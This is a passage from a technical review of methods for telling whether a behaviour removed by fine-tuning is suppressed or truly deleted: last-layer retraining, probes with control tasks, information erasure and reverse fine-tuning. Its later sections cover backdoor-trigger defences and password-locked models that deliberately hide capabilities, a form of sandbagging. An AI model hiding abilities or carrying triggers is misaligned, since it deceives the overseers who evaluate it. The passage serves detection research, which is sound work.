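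They then varied the balance within each class, setting the size of the rare group to between 5% and 100% of the common one, separately for the original training and for the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when the balance was worse. A last layer refitted at a given ratio also had a worst-group accuracy close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, although it is based on five ratios and three seeds. On CelebA, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 depending on the retraining ratio.

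The earlier gains on Waterbirds arose because the held-out data came from the validation set, where the background matches the bird only half the time. On CelebA and CivilComments, they arose because the class-balancing method used to train the original networks had made them unusually poor, which left more room for improvement.

MultiNLI did not fit the pattern completely, because accuracy on it fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mix for MultiNLI contains more of the common groups. Equal groups are therefore a sound default for a test, but they do not guarantee the highest score a last layer could reach.

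Unbalanced data can make a tester conclude that a surviving pathway has been deleted. Suppose that the last hidden state still carries a reading of the BRIEF tag, but a noisy one that is right 90% of the time. It also carries the type of question exactly. In the tester's data, the tag determines the correct length, but 95% of the tagged questions are factual and 95% of the untagged ones are open-ended. Logistic regression weights each signal by the logarithm of its odds of being right, so the fitted layer is

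output = 2.20 · (tag reading) + 2.94 · (question type),

where 2.20 = ln(0.90/0.10) and 2.94 = ln(0.95/0.05). Whenever the two signals disagree, the question type wins. The refitted model answers factual questions briefly and open-ended ones at length whatever the tag, and its conditional effect D is 0. If the tester instead uses equal numbers of all four combinations, the question type predicts nothing and gets a weight of zero. The model then follows the tag reading, and D is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The hidden states are the same in both cases.

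The same imbalance can also produce a false success. If the test questions have the same 95% pattern, the layer that ignores the tag gets 95% of them right. Measuring D on matched pairs exposes the error.

Retraining on such pairs as well solves the problem in training, because every property of the question is then equally common in both states. This balances even shortcut cues the tester has not thought of, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had to know the cue to form the groups for their version of deep feature reweighting. The pairs cannot balance anything that comes with the tag, such as a capitalised first word, so the version with a neutral word is still necessary.

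Some conditions, such as the gender of a person in a photograph, can't be added or removed at will, so a tester has to balance existing data. Hill and colleagues found that on CelebA, cutting every group down to the size of the smallest one consistently worked better for last-layer retraining than repeating rare examples or giving them more weight. If the cue is unknown, the tester can use automatic feature reweighting, which weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct class and γ sets the strength of the reweighting. Examples the network got wrong count for more, which Hill and colleagues regard as an indirect way of balancing the groups.

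### Networks that lost an ability they once had

When refitting succeeds and the controls fail, the early stages of the pathway are working and the final weighting was at fault. However, the benchmark networks learned the shortcut from the start, so they never had the correct behaviour to lose, and later training had no chance to damage their early layers. In the model with the BRIEF tag, the rewards for long answers might have done such damage.

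Research on continual learning is more relevant. It studies networks that train on one task after another and often become much worse at the earlier tasks. To find out how much of the earlier learning remains, researchers fit a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states. Fitting a probe on the last hidden state is the same as retraining the last layer.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used a simple example to show why ordinary accuracy can mislead. If training only rearranges the numbers in the hidden state, the old final layer applies its weights to the wrong numbers and fails, even though no information has been lost. In the two-feature model, changing (c, s) to (s, c) would make the question type determine the length of the answer. The paper therefore defines representation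 forgetting as the accuracy of the best linear probe before the new task minus the accuracy of the best one after it.

In one experiment, an image network learned half of the classes in a ten-class dataset and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to 63.6%. The best probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, so refitting recovered about 74% of the loss. The damage was concentrated near the output. Probes on the earliest layers did slightly better after the second task than before, while the probe on the last block lost 5.7 points.

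Longer sequences did more harm. After ten tasks, accuracy on the first task had dropped from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide had almost the same accuracy (21.2%), but its probe reached 70.5%, so it contained more usable information. Results like these led some researchers to argue that forgetting happens mainly in the last layer, a view that *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) summarises.

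However, high probe accuracy does not show that the information survived from the first task. Davari and colleagues reran the ten-task sequence with networks that saw each example only once. Accuracy on the first task was 18.6% immediately after training on it, but a probe for that task reached 39.8% after nine more tasks. The increase can hardly have been retained from the first task, so it must have come from features the networks learned on other tasks or from fitting the probe.

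The missing baseline is the probe's accuracy before the network has learned the task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment that includes this baseline. The experiment trained a network on tasks made from a hundred-class image dataset, one at a time, and fitted a probe for the fifth task at each stage. Once the network moved on to later tasks, the probe's accuracy quickly fell to its level from before the fifth task. By that standard, the network soon lost what it had gained from the fifth task, although its general image features still supported fair accuracy. The same was true of the training examples that the network had memorised most strongly.

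A similar baseline exists for models that have unlearned a class of image. Yong and colleagues fitted probes to the hidden states of several such models. A probe identified the unwanted class with 98.2% accuracy in the original network, and with 45.1% accuracy in a network retrained without that class, even though the retrained network never predicted the class itself. Probe accuracy after unlearning should therefore be judged on a scale from 45.1% to 98.2%, where a score of 50% would mean that almost no information about the class had survived. Several unlearning methods cut output accuracy on the class to zero, but a probe could still recover it easily.

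The UNSIR method left the class at 54.2%, near the bottom of the scale. But probe accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep fell to 23.9%, from about 98% in the original model. UNSIR had disrupted the hidden states in general, so it is a poor example of selective deletion. A tester can avoid mistaking general damage for selective deletion by also probing for something the model should still represent, such as the subject of the question.

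More recent work suggests that rearrangement and real loss often occur together. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear map that realigned a network's later hidden states restored most of its accuracy on the first of two tasks. Of the training strategies tested, only Learning without Forgetting, which uses the earlier network's outputs as extra training targets, allowed full recovery. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) acknowledges the criticism that a successful probe need not mean the knowledge survived, so it combines probes with saved checkpoints and a test that resets the classifier to measure how much performance returns.

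The small language models of Luo and colleagues are the nearest match to the BRIEF example, since fine-tuning made them stop doing something they had done before. Their hidden states were measured just before the final layer, so the measurements cover the same information that last-layer retraining can use. Linear probes at that point confirmed that information about the dropped rules remained after the models stopped using them. The mathematical account of the fast phase treats the model as a linear layer on top of fixed features. That account holds strictly only for the lowest level of rules, but it suggests that last-layer retraining should work best on a behaviour that disappeared recently.

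Luo and colleagues also tested whether the continued push against the dropped rules eventually destroyed the hidden information. They changed the training so that an option stopped contributing once its score was far enough below the best one. The information still decayed on the same schedule, which supports their explanation that random variation between batches destroyed it. For the BRIEF tag, this would mean that the pathway can keep decaying as long as training continues, even after the rewards have finished changing answer length.

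It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. The gap between losing the behaviour and losing the information appeared again in a model trained on English and Turkish, but only in some cases in two versions of the code-writing model Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). A developer who saved copies of a model at several points in the later training can test it directly by refitting the last layer of each copy on the same paired examples. If the conditional effect returns in the early copies but not in the late ones, the information stopped reaching the last layer somewhere in between, although an earlier layer may still hold it.

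## When last-layer retraining gives the wrong answer

Last-layer retraining can make an intact pathway look deleted if the information does not reach the last hidden state in a usable form. It can also make a deleted pathway look suppressed if the new layer learns the behaviour from the balanced examples.

### Information that stops short of the last layer

If an earlier layer may still hold the information, the tester can fit the new layer on features from the whole network. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image classifier on unbalanced data, froze it and joined the features from all its layers into one list. They then fitted a linear layer to that list on group-balanced images, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They kept the features with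 the largest weights and fitted a new linear layer to those alone.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, last layer only | Worst-group accuracy, features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gain on CelebA is probably real, since the standard deviations over five seeds were below one point. The gain on skin lesions is no larger than the variation between seeds. Performance on Waterbirds got worse, which Hameed and colleagues attribute to the dataset being easy, because ImageNet features alone do well on it. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so the last hidden state lacked little useful information on these benchmarks. When they selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from early layers, probably because strong shortcut cues are easy to find there.

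Using every layer also makes the opposite error more likely, because the earliest layers of any network contain nearly everything in the input, and a classifier can succeed there even if no pathway survives. Fitting a separate classifier at each layer, in both the model under test and the comparison model, is therefore more informative. Suppose classifiers for the BRIEF tag reach 99% accuracy at layer 4 and 55% at the last layer in both models, but at layer 16 they reach 97% in the model under test and 70% in the comparison model. The gap at layer 16 suggests that the tested model still carries the tag further than a model that never learned it, and that a later layer blocks it.

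### Features that mix the condition with the cue

Information can also reach the last hidden state in a form that a linear layer cannot fully separate from the shortcut cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this in photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. To get a balanced set, they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

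Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, previously the worst group, from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making that group the worst. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by about 13 points, less than the 21-point gain for the original worst group.

Le and colleagues then used activation maps to examine which parts of the picture each number in the last hidden state responded to. The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of those numbers, including some that responded only to the patch. But some of the numbers it kept responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch instead when one was present. The evidence consists of example images, and they caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

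Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of this mixing to global average pooling. An image network of this type produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its average. In the two-part Dominoes images, one grid may respond to the digit at some positions and to the photograph at others, but the final layer receives only the average of these responses.

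To measure the mixing, they replaced the core part of each picture with the core part of another and recorded how much the output changed (E_core). They did the same for the cue (E_cue) and calculated

core effect percentage = average of E_core / (E_core + E_cue) × 100%.

A network trained without any shortcut scored 95.6%. Training with the shortcut lowered the score to 69.9%, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 81.6%. Chew and Wang then replaced the average with a small attention module that calculates a weight for each position from the picture. They trained this module and the last layer on balanced data with the earlier layers frozen, and the score rose to 95.2%.

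Accuracy improved less. On Dominoes pictures where the cue pointed to the wrong label, it was 75.6% with last-layer retraining and 79.0% with the attention module. On a harder set of animal pictures, it was 63.2% and 67.1%. The extra trainable weights do not explain the gains, because retraining the last convolutional layer as well involved even more weights and helped less. The module had no advantage on coloured digits, where the core feature and the cue occupy the same positions.

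Some simple algebra shows why mixing usually causes a partial failure. Let c be the core feature and s the cue, and suppose that two of the averaged features are c + s and c + 2s. The final layer can still recover c, because

2(c + s) − (c + 2s) = c.

But if each feature also contains independent noise of size σ, the noise in the result is √(2² + 1²) · σ, or about 2.2σ. If every feature mixes c and s in the same proportion, no choice of weights separates them. A recovered fraction of 0.5 could therefore occur even if the early pathway is fully intact, because its signal is hard to separate out.

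### Features that training really did lose

Last-layer retraining sometimes fails because the earlier layers no longer carry the information it needs. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes where two properties predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured one property and neglected the other. When the two properties were shape and colour, a linear classifier could read shape less accurately from two upper layers of the trained network than from the same layers of an untrained one, so training had reduced the shape information in those layers.

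They also tested whether a more flexible classifier could find a neglected feature. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a difficult one that depended on a nonlinear combination of values. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied on the easy one once it matched 80% of the time. At that point, classifiers could no longer reliably recover the difficult feature from the last hidden layer, and nonlinear classifiers did hardly better than linear ones.

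Yet a classifier could still decode a single input value from the difficult half with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept information about individual inputs but did not combine it into the difficult feature. Likewise, a model might still represent the word BRIEF at the start of a prompt without turning it into a signal about length. The comparison is inexact because these networks never learned the difficult feature, whereas the model with the BRIEF tag once had the whole pathway from tag to length. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) has since extended this work to other influences on what a network represents.

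### When the new layer learns the task itself

With enough examples, a classifier trained on hidden states may succeed because of its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained classifiers on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the same 45, so "dog" might have label 17 wherever it occurred. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the classifier has to memorise them. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

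A linear classifier scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the first score to 97.3% and the second to 92.8%, cutting selectivity to 4.5 points, because the larger classifier was much more able to memorise labels. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Training on fewer examples also raised selectivity on this task, but dropout, a common way to discourage memorising, did not do so consistently.

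Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a classifier memorise their labels.

A better control task for the BRIEF tag than shuffling the training questions' labels uses 40 arbitrary opening words, such as LEMON and TABLE, and randomly assigns each one the label "brief" or "long". Every word appears before questions in both the training and the test set. If the classifier learns these labels almost as well as it learns BRIEF, the last hidden state contains information about opening words in general, and success with the tag is weak evidence that the pathway survived. Shuffled labels can't test this, because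 a classifier trained on them will score about 50% on new questions whatever model it reads. A score well above 50% shows that information has leaked between the training and test sets, but a score of 50% does not show that the pathway survived.

More specific controls can rule out particular properties that a classifier might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers outperformed this control. A developer could similarly shuffle the BRIEF labels within each subject or type of question.

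*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining a model's internals, still presents selectivity as the standard correction for this error. But low selectivity only suggests the error and doesn't prove it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. This gap made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other tests in the study suggested otherwise. The study concluded that the hidden states may help with a random task, so a high control score may not be due entirely to the classifier.

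### Readable but unused information

Even if the classifier only uses information already in the model, that information may not affect the model's behaviour. Researchers test this by erasing the information and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the last hidden states of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's final layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

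| Property erased | Classifier accuracy before erasure | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a classifier could identify the start of a phrase well above the 59.3% available from guessing, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Part-of-speech information clearly mattered for word prediction. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties studied, classifier accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to word prediction. Elazar and colleagues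 also supplied the erased labels again and retrained the final layer. If performance returns, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two newer erasure methods that aim to remove the target property with less effect on other information.

As a shortcut, many researchers remove only the single direction their classifier found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a hidden state holds the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the classifier reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new classifier can read the second. If the model relied on the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it relied on the second, its performance doesn't change, and the information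 looks unused even though the model depends on it.

Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained to track a running quantity. Classifiers refitted after the removal regained their original accuracy. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

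Erasure also has limits. In one run, Jiang removed 23 directions, which reduced a linear classifier to chance, but the network still solved its task well. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained models, the erasure usually reached its limit of 256 directions before classifiers fell to chance.

The same information can be essential to one task and almost irrelevant to another. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied models trained to close nested brackets. A linear classifier could estimate how many brackets were open, but the models apparently did not use this information, since erasing the estimate did not lower accuracy in the harder tests. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking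 a random link lowered it by 0.014. Jiang's networks, by contrast, had to output the nesting depth, and erasing 32 depth directions from one of them removed 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions.

Calling the depth estimate "unused" may still be too strong, since Sharma and colleagues also found that these directions help determine where attention goes.

In the BRIEF example, the developer should first erase the tag's directions from the original model. The model under test already ignores the tag, so erasing them from that model should change nothing, whether the pathway is suppressed or deleted. If erasure removes the conditional effect D from the original model, the directions were part of a working pathway. After retraining, the developer can erase the same directions from the recovered model. A large drop in D suggests that the recovered model is using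 them again. If D doesn't drop, the result is inconclusive, because later training may have moved the information to other directions.

### Applying the test to a language model

The final layer of a language model has a row of weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers in the hidden state, it has about 100 million weights, far too many to fit on a few hundred pairs. Testers therefore usually fit a small classifier that predicts "brief" or "long" from the hidden state. If the classifier's accuracy on balanced pairs is a, its conditional effect is D = 2a − 1. This D describes only the classifier. The model still writes long answers, and their length depends on whether it stops or continues after each token.

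A developer who has a saved copy of the original model can avoid fitting anything, by attaching the original final layer to the hidden states of the model under test. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used this kind of swap to study how language models develop in training. If h is the hidden state and w the row of weights for one token, the token's score is h · w, and the change in score between two copies of the model is

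Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

Swapping only the final layer shows whether the hidden state already contains information that the model's output does not reflect. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B assigned a higher probability to "is" than to "are". With the final layer from the end of training, the same hidden state produced a higher probability for "are". The hidden state already contained the information about number, but the early final layer did not yet use it to predict the right verb.

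If restoring the original final layer makes the BRIEF tag work again, that is good evidence of suppression, because the swap involves no new training that could have taught the behaviour. If the tag still doesn't work, the result is less informative, because later training may have rearranged the hidden state. A test that compares only two tokens, as in this experiment, can also suggest success when the model would actually choose a third.

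Several recent experiments have found the same gap between a model's hidden states and its answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the last hidden states from trials where a model had chosen the wrong answer. In one condition, the classifier identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that information can be readable in early layers without having the expected causal effect, and recommends testing readability and causal effect separately.

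The BRIEF tag is especially easy for a classifier to detect because its words are in the prompt. Attention lets a language model use earlier text whenever it computes a new hidden state. A comparison model that never learned to shorten its answers may still carry the word BRIEF into later hidden states, for instance because opening words help it predict what follows. A classifier could then detect the tag with near-perfect accuracy in both models.

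He and colleagues compared their classifiers with four controls: an untrained model, the prompt's words alone, random numbers in place of hidden states, and shuffled labels. For the BRIEF tag, the prompt's words alone would give 100% accuracy, so a high score on the hidden states is unremarkable unless the comparison model scores lower.

A more useful test is whether the hidden state represents a request for brevity. The developer can train the classifier on untagged prompts that ask for a short or a long answer in ordinary words, then apply it unchanged to the BRIEF pairs. Because the training prompts don't contain the tag, the classifier cannot have learned from them what the tag means. The developer must also run this test on the comparison model, because that model may associate the English word "brief" with short answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a similarly strict standard for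 information about cause and effect. Its classifier must give the opposite answer when the evidence in a matched prompt is reversed, while sham and random-direction controls must stay at chance.

Attention can also cause the opposite error. In the bracket models, information about the matching opener reached the closing bracket in a single attention step. When Sharma and colleagues copied correct hidden states into a corrupted run at the closing bracket, they recovered nothing before that step and everything after it. If later training breaks such a step, the tag's information may remain intact at its own position but not reach the end of the prompt, where the tester is looking. A classifier at the tag's position would succeed in almost any model, so only reverse fine-tuning can show whether the connection is easy to repair.

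### Checks for suspicious results

| Pattern | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The last layer fails, but the model otherwise works normally | False "deleted": an earlier layer still holds the information | Fit a classifier at every layer, in the comparison model as well |
| Recovery is partial, and the shortcut cue still changes the answer | False "deleted": the features mix condition and cue | Change the condition and the cue separately; for images, replace average pooling with an attention module |
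| A classifier finds the tag at its own position but not at the end of the prompt | False "deleted": attention no longer carries the tag forward | Use reverse fine-tuning on both models |
| The comparison model does equally well | False "survives": the examples teach the task, or any such model reveals the tag | Judge only the lead over the comparison model |
| A randomly initialised network does equally well | False "survives": the condition is easy to read through random weights | Use that network's score as the baseline |
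| Accuracy on new questions is well above 50% with shuffled labels or random features | False "survives": the training and test sets overlap | Split the data again, keeping each pair together |
| The classifier learns arbitrary opening words as easily as the tag | False "survives": it identifies words, not their effect on length | Train it on ordinary requests for short and long answers, then test it on the tag |
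| Erasing the tag does not change the original model's behaviour | False "survives" if the information was never used, or an incomplete erasure | Refit the classifier after erasure, and compare with random directions |

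## Fine-tuning on a few examples when the hidden behaviour is known

Reverse fine-tuning can change every layer, so it can also teach the behaviour from scratch. A tester therefore has to keep the training brief and give the comparison model exactly the same training. Researchers have checked how well this works on models whose hidden contents they planted themselves.

### The procedure

The training examples come in matched pairs, with and without the tag, and the difficult choice is how many to use. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether image classifiers had really stopped responding to a trigger, a planted pattern that makes a classifier give a particular label. They retrained the classifiers on one to ten images with the trigger, depending on its type. For one type they used five, because ten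 would have taught the trigger to a classifier that had never learned it. Before training the model under test, a tester can find this limit by training separate copies of the comparison model on 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs. The right number is the largest that leaves the copies' conditional effect D low.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can still take many training steps. Greenblatt and colleagues found that many passes over a small set of examples worked best. Min and colleagues made five passes over 1,000 images, nearly all of them ordinary images that kept general accuracy from falling. Researchers should therefore report both the number of examples and the number of steps.

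Jain and colleagues, who introduced reverse fine-tuning, set its learning rate below that of the fine-tuning that had hidden the behaviour. If such small adjustments bring the behaviour back, most of the pathway that produces it must have survived. In one of their experiments, a larger rate gave worse results than a smaller one after about 1,000 steps, apparently because the larger adjustments disrupted the model and it had to learn the task again. With a small rate, however, the behaviour may not return in the time allowed even if its pathway is intact. Before concluding that the pathway is gone, the tester should repeat the run on both models at the rate of the earlier fine-tuning.

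The tester can update all the weights or use a low-rank update. LoRA, the usual low-rank method, leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer applies W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. An update of this size can be enough to hide an ability. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used LoRA to train models that answered correctly only when the prompt contained a password. But if a low-rank update fails to restore a behaviour, the repair may have needed changes that the low rank ruled out, so updating all the weights is safer if the tester has the computing resources.

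The last choice is when to measure. The table gives invented results for the BRIEF tag, where the original model has a D of 0.86.

| Training steps | D, model under test | D, comparison model | Recovered fraction, model under test | Recovered fraction, comparison model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
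| 100 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

At 30 steps the lead is clear evidence of suppression, but by 300 steps the comparison model has learned the tag and the lead has disappeared. Checkpoints should be close together at the start and further apart later, and the tester should decide in advance which one to use for the comparison. Trial runs on separate questions can help with that choice. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) set aside 400 questions and used only those to supply demonstrations and tune each method.

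### A model that counts letters

The main experiments by Jain and colleagues used a language model with about three million parameters. Each prompt began with a symbol for a task, such as counting, and a symbol for a letter. A long string of letters followed, and the model had to count how often the chosen letter occurred in the last 40 positions. The opening symbols are the identifier, which selects a capability C, and the string is the material x_d that C works on.

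Written out for a model M, the readout test that defines possessing a capability must hold at some layer l for every input x with that identifier:

Readₗ(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an adding circuit built for 8-bit numbers can add only those. It does not require the model's behaviour to depend on the identifier. A model that counted the letter a on every prompt, whatever the opening symbols, would possess the capability even though its conditional effect D would be zero. Possessing a capability in this sense is therefore a weaker condition than having a working conditional pathway.

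During pretraining, the model learned to count several letters, mostly a. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b, it could answer with g(f_C(x_d)), where f_C counts a and g is the wrapper that adds one. Jain and colleagues expected a model to rely on a wrapper if it had hardly ever counted b in pretraining, and they varied b's share of the counting questions from 0.1% to 30%.

To find the wrapper, they looked for neurons whose removal should help the model count a again. If L is the model's error on that task, setting a weight w to zero changes L by approximately −w · ∂L/∂w, so they removed the neurons with the largest values of w · ∂L/∂w. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a and lowered accuracy on b. Choosing the neurons requires the correct counts of a, but removing so few could hardly create a counter that was not already there. In a second type of model, built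 by translating a program directly into weights, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a by more than 60%.

Reverse fine-tuning then trained the model to count the letter *a* again. The control, which had learned to count *b* in pretraining, learned to count *a* for the first time. It was a demanding baseline because it already knew how to count a letter.

If *b* had been common in pretraining, the tested model needed between 100 and 1,000 steps to count *a* well. If *b* had been rare, it needed about 3,000 steps, while the control needed 4,500. The first result is strong evidence that the ability survived, but the second is much weaker evidence because the control took only one and a half times as long. However, the control reached perfect accuracy only at the larger learning rate, whereas the tested models also recovered at the smaller one.

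The slower case is more relevant to the BRIEF tag. When b was common, the model could already count it, so fine-tuning required little change to how it counted a. When b was rare, the model based its new answers on the old count, and the later training changed how it used that count.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the ability directly, by training the model to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. Like rewarding long answers to tagged prompts, this training contradicts the condition itself. The ability to count a's returned about as quickly as before and sooner than in the controls, even though the controls had never received the contradictory training and so had less to undo.

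Another experiment gave the counting task three interchangeable names in pretraining, two of which appeared only with requests to count a. Fine-tuning the model to count b under the third name left it unable to count a under that name. It still counted a perfectly under the other two, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. A developer can use the same check before any retraining. If the original model had also learned to answer briefly after a second tag, such as SHORT, and the model being tested still does so, the later stages of the pathway are working.

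When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the translated program at a learning rate of 0.01, reverse fine-tuning at 0.0001 restored its ability to count a. When they fine-tuned it at 0.1, reverse fine-tuning at 0.001 did not. They conclude that the larger rate had damaged the original mechanism. This is evidence that reverse fine-tuning does not restore every ability, but the failure alone does not prove deletion, because the reverse run's learning rate was a hundred times smaller than that of the original fine-tuning.

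### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on 91-million-parameter language models trained to write children's stories. Each story in the training data came with a list of features, such as "Dialogue" or "Twist". In this example, the condition is the word "Twist" in the prompt, and the behaviour is a surprising turn in the story.

They tried to remove the behaviour in three ways. The first, filtering, continued training on stories without twists. The second also added the label "Twist" to some of those stories, so the label no longer predicted a twist. The third replaced the label "Foreshadowing" with "Twist", which gave the word a new meaning. They then retrained each model, and a control that had never seen a twist, on stories that all had twists. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' new stories contained a twist.

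| How they removed twists | Learning rate of the removal | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | larger | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and false "Twist" labels | larger | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and swapped labels | larger | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | smaller | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and false "Twist" labels | smaller | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
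| Filtering and swapped labels | smaller | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, never saw twists | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fairest comparison is between the control and the models trained with false labels, because each wrote twists in 12% of its stories before retraining. After 30 steps, the control reached 31%, while the false-label model trained at the larger learning rate reached 56% and the one trained at the smaller rate reached 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81% and the false-label models no longer had a consistent lead. Filtering alone left twists in 44% or 69% of stories, so those models had not lost the behaviour.

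These percentages are probably imprecise. All but one are multiples of 1/16, rounded, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories. In that case, 56% and 31% would be nine stories and five, and the 25-point difference would have a standard error of about 17 points. The drop from 88% to 50% and the rise back to 75% in one row also look like noise. The judging model was right on 92% of test stories, so some of the initial 12% may be the judge's mistakes, particularly in the control.

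The models' prediction error on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the tested models but never fell as low in the control. Linear classifiers could also detect twists from the tested models' hidden states almost as well as before fine-tuning.

The experiment provides less evidence about the condition. Every retraining story had a twist, and Jain and colleagues measured twists in response to prompts that requested them, so a model that put a twist in every story would have scored just as well. They would have needed to retrain on stories with and without twists and measure D to find out whether the word "Twist" had regained its influence.

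### Models locked with a password

Testers know that the hidden ability is present in the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. For programming, they locked DeepSeek-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, by training it to imitate a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. Most prompts without the password contained a wrong one, so the model had to recognise the right password instead of reacting to any extra sentence.

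When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on programming and mathematics, which require long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, recovery took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

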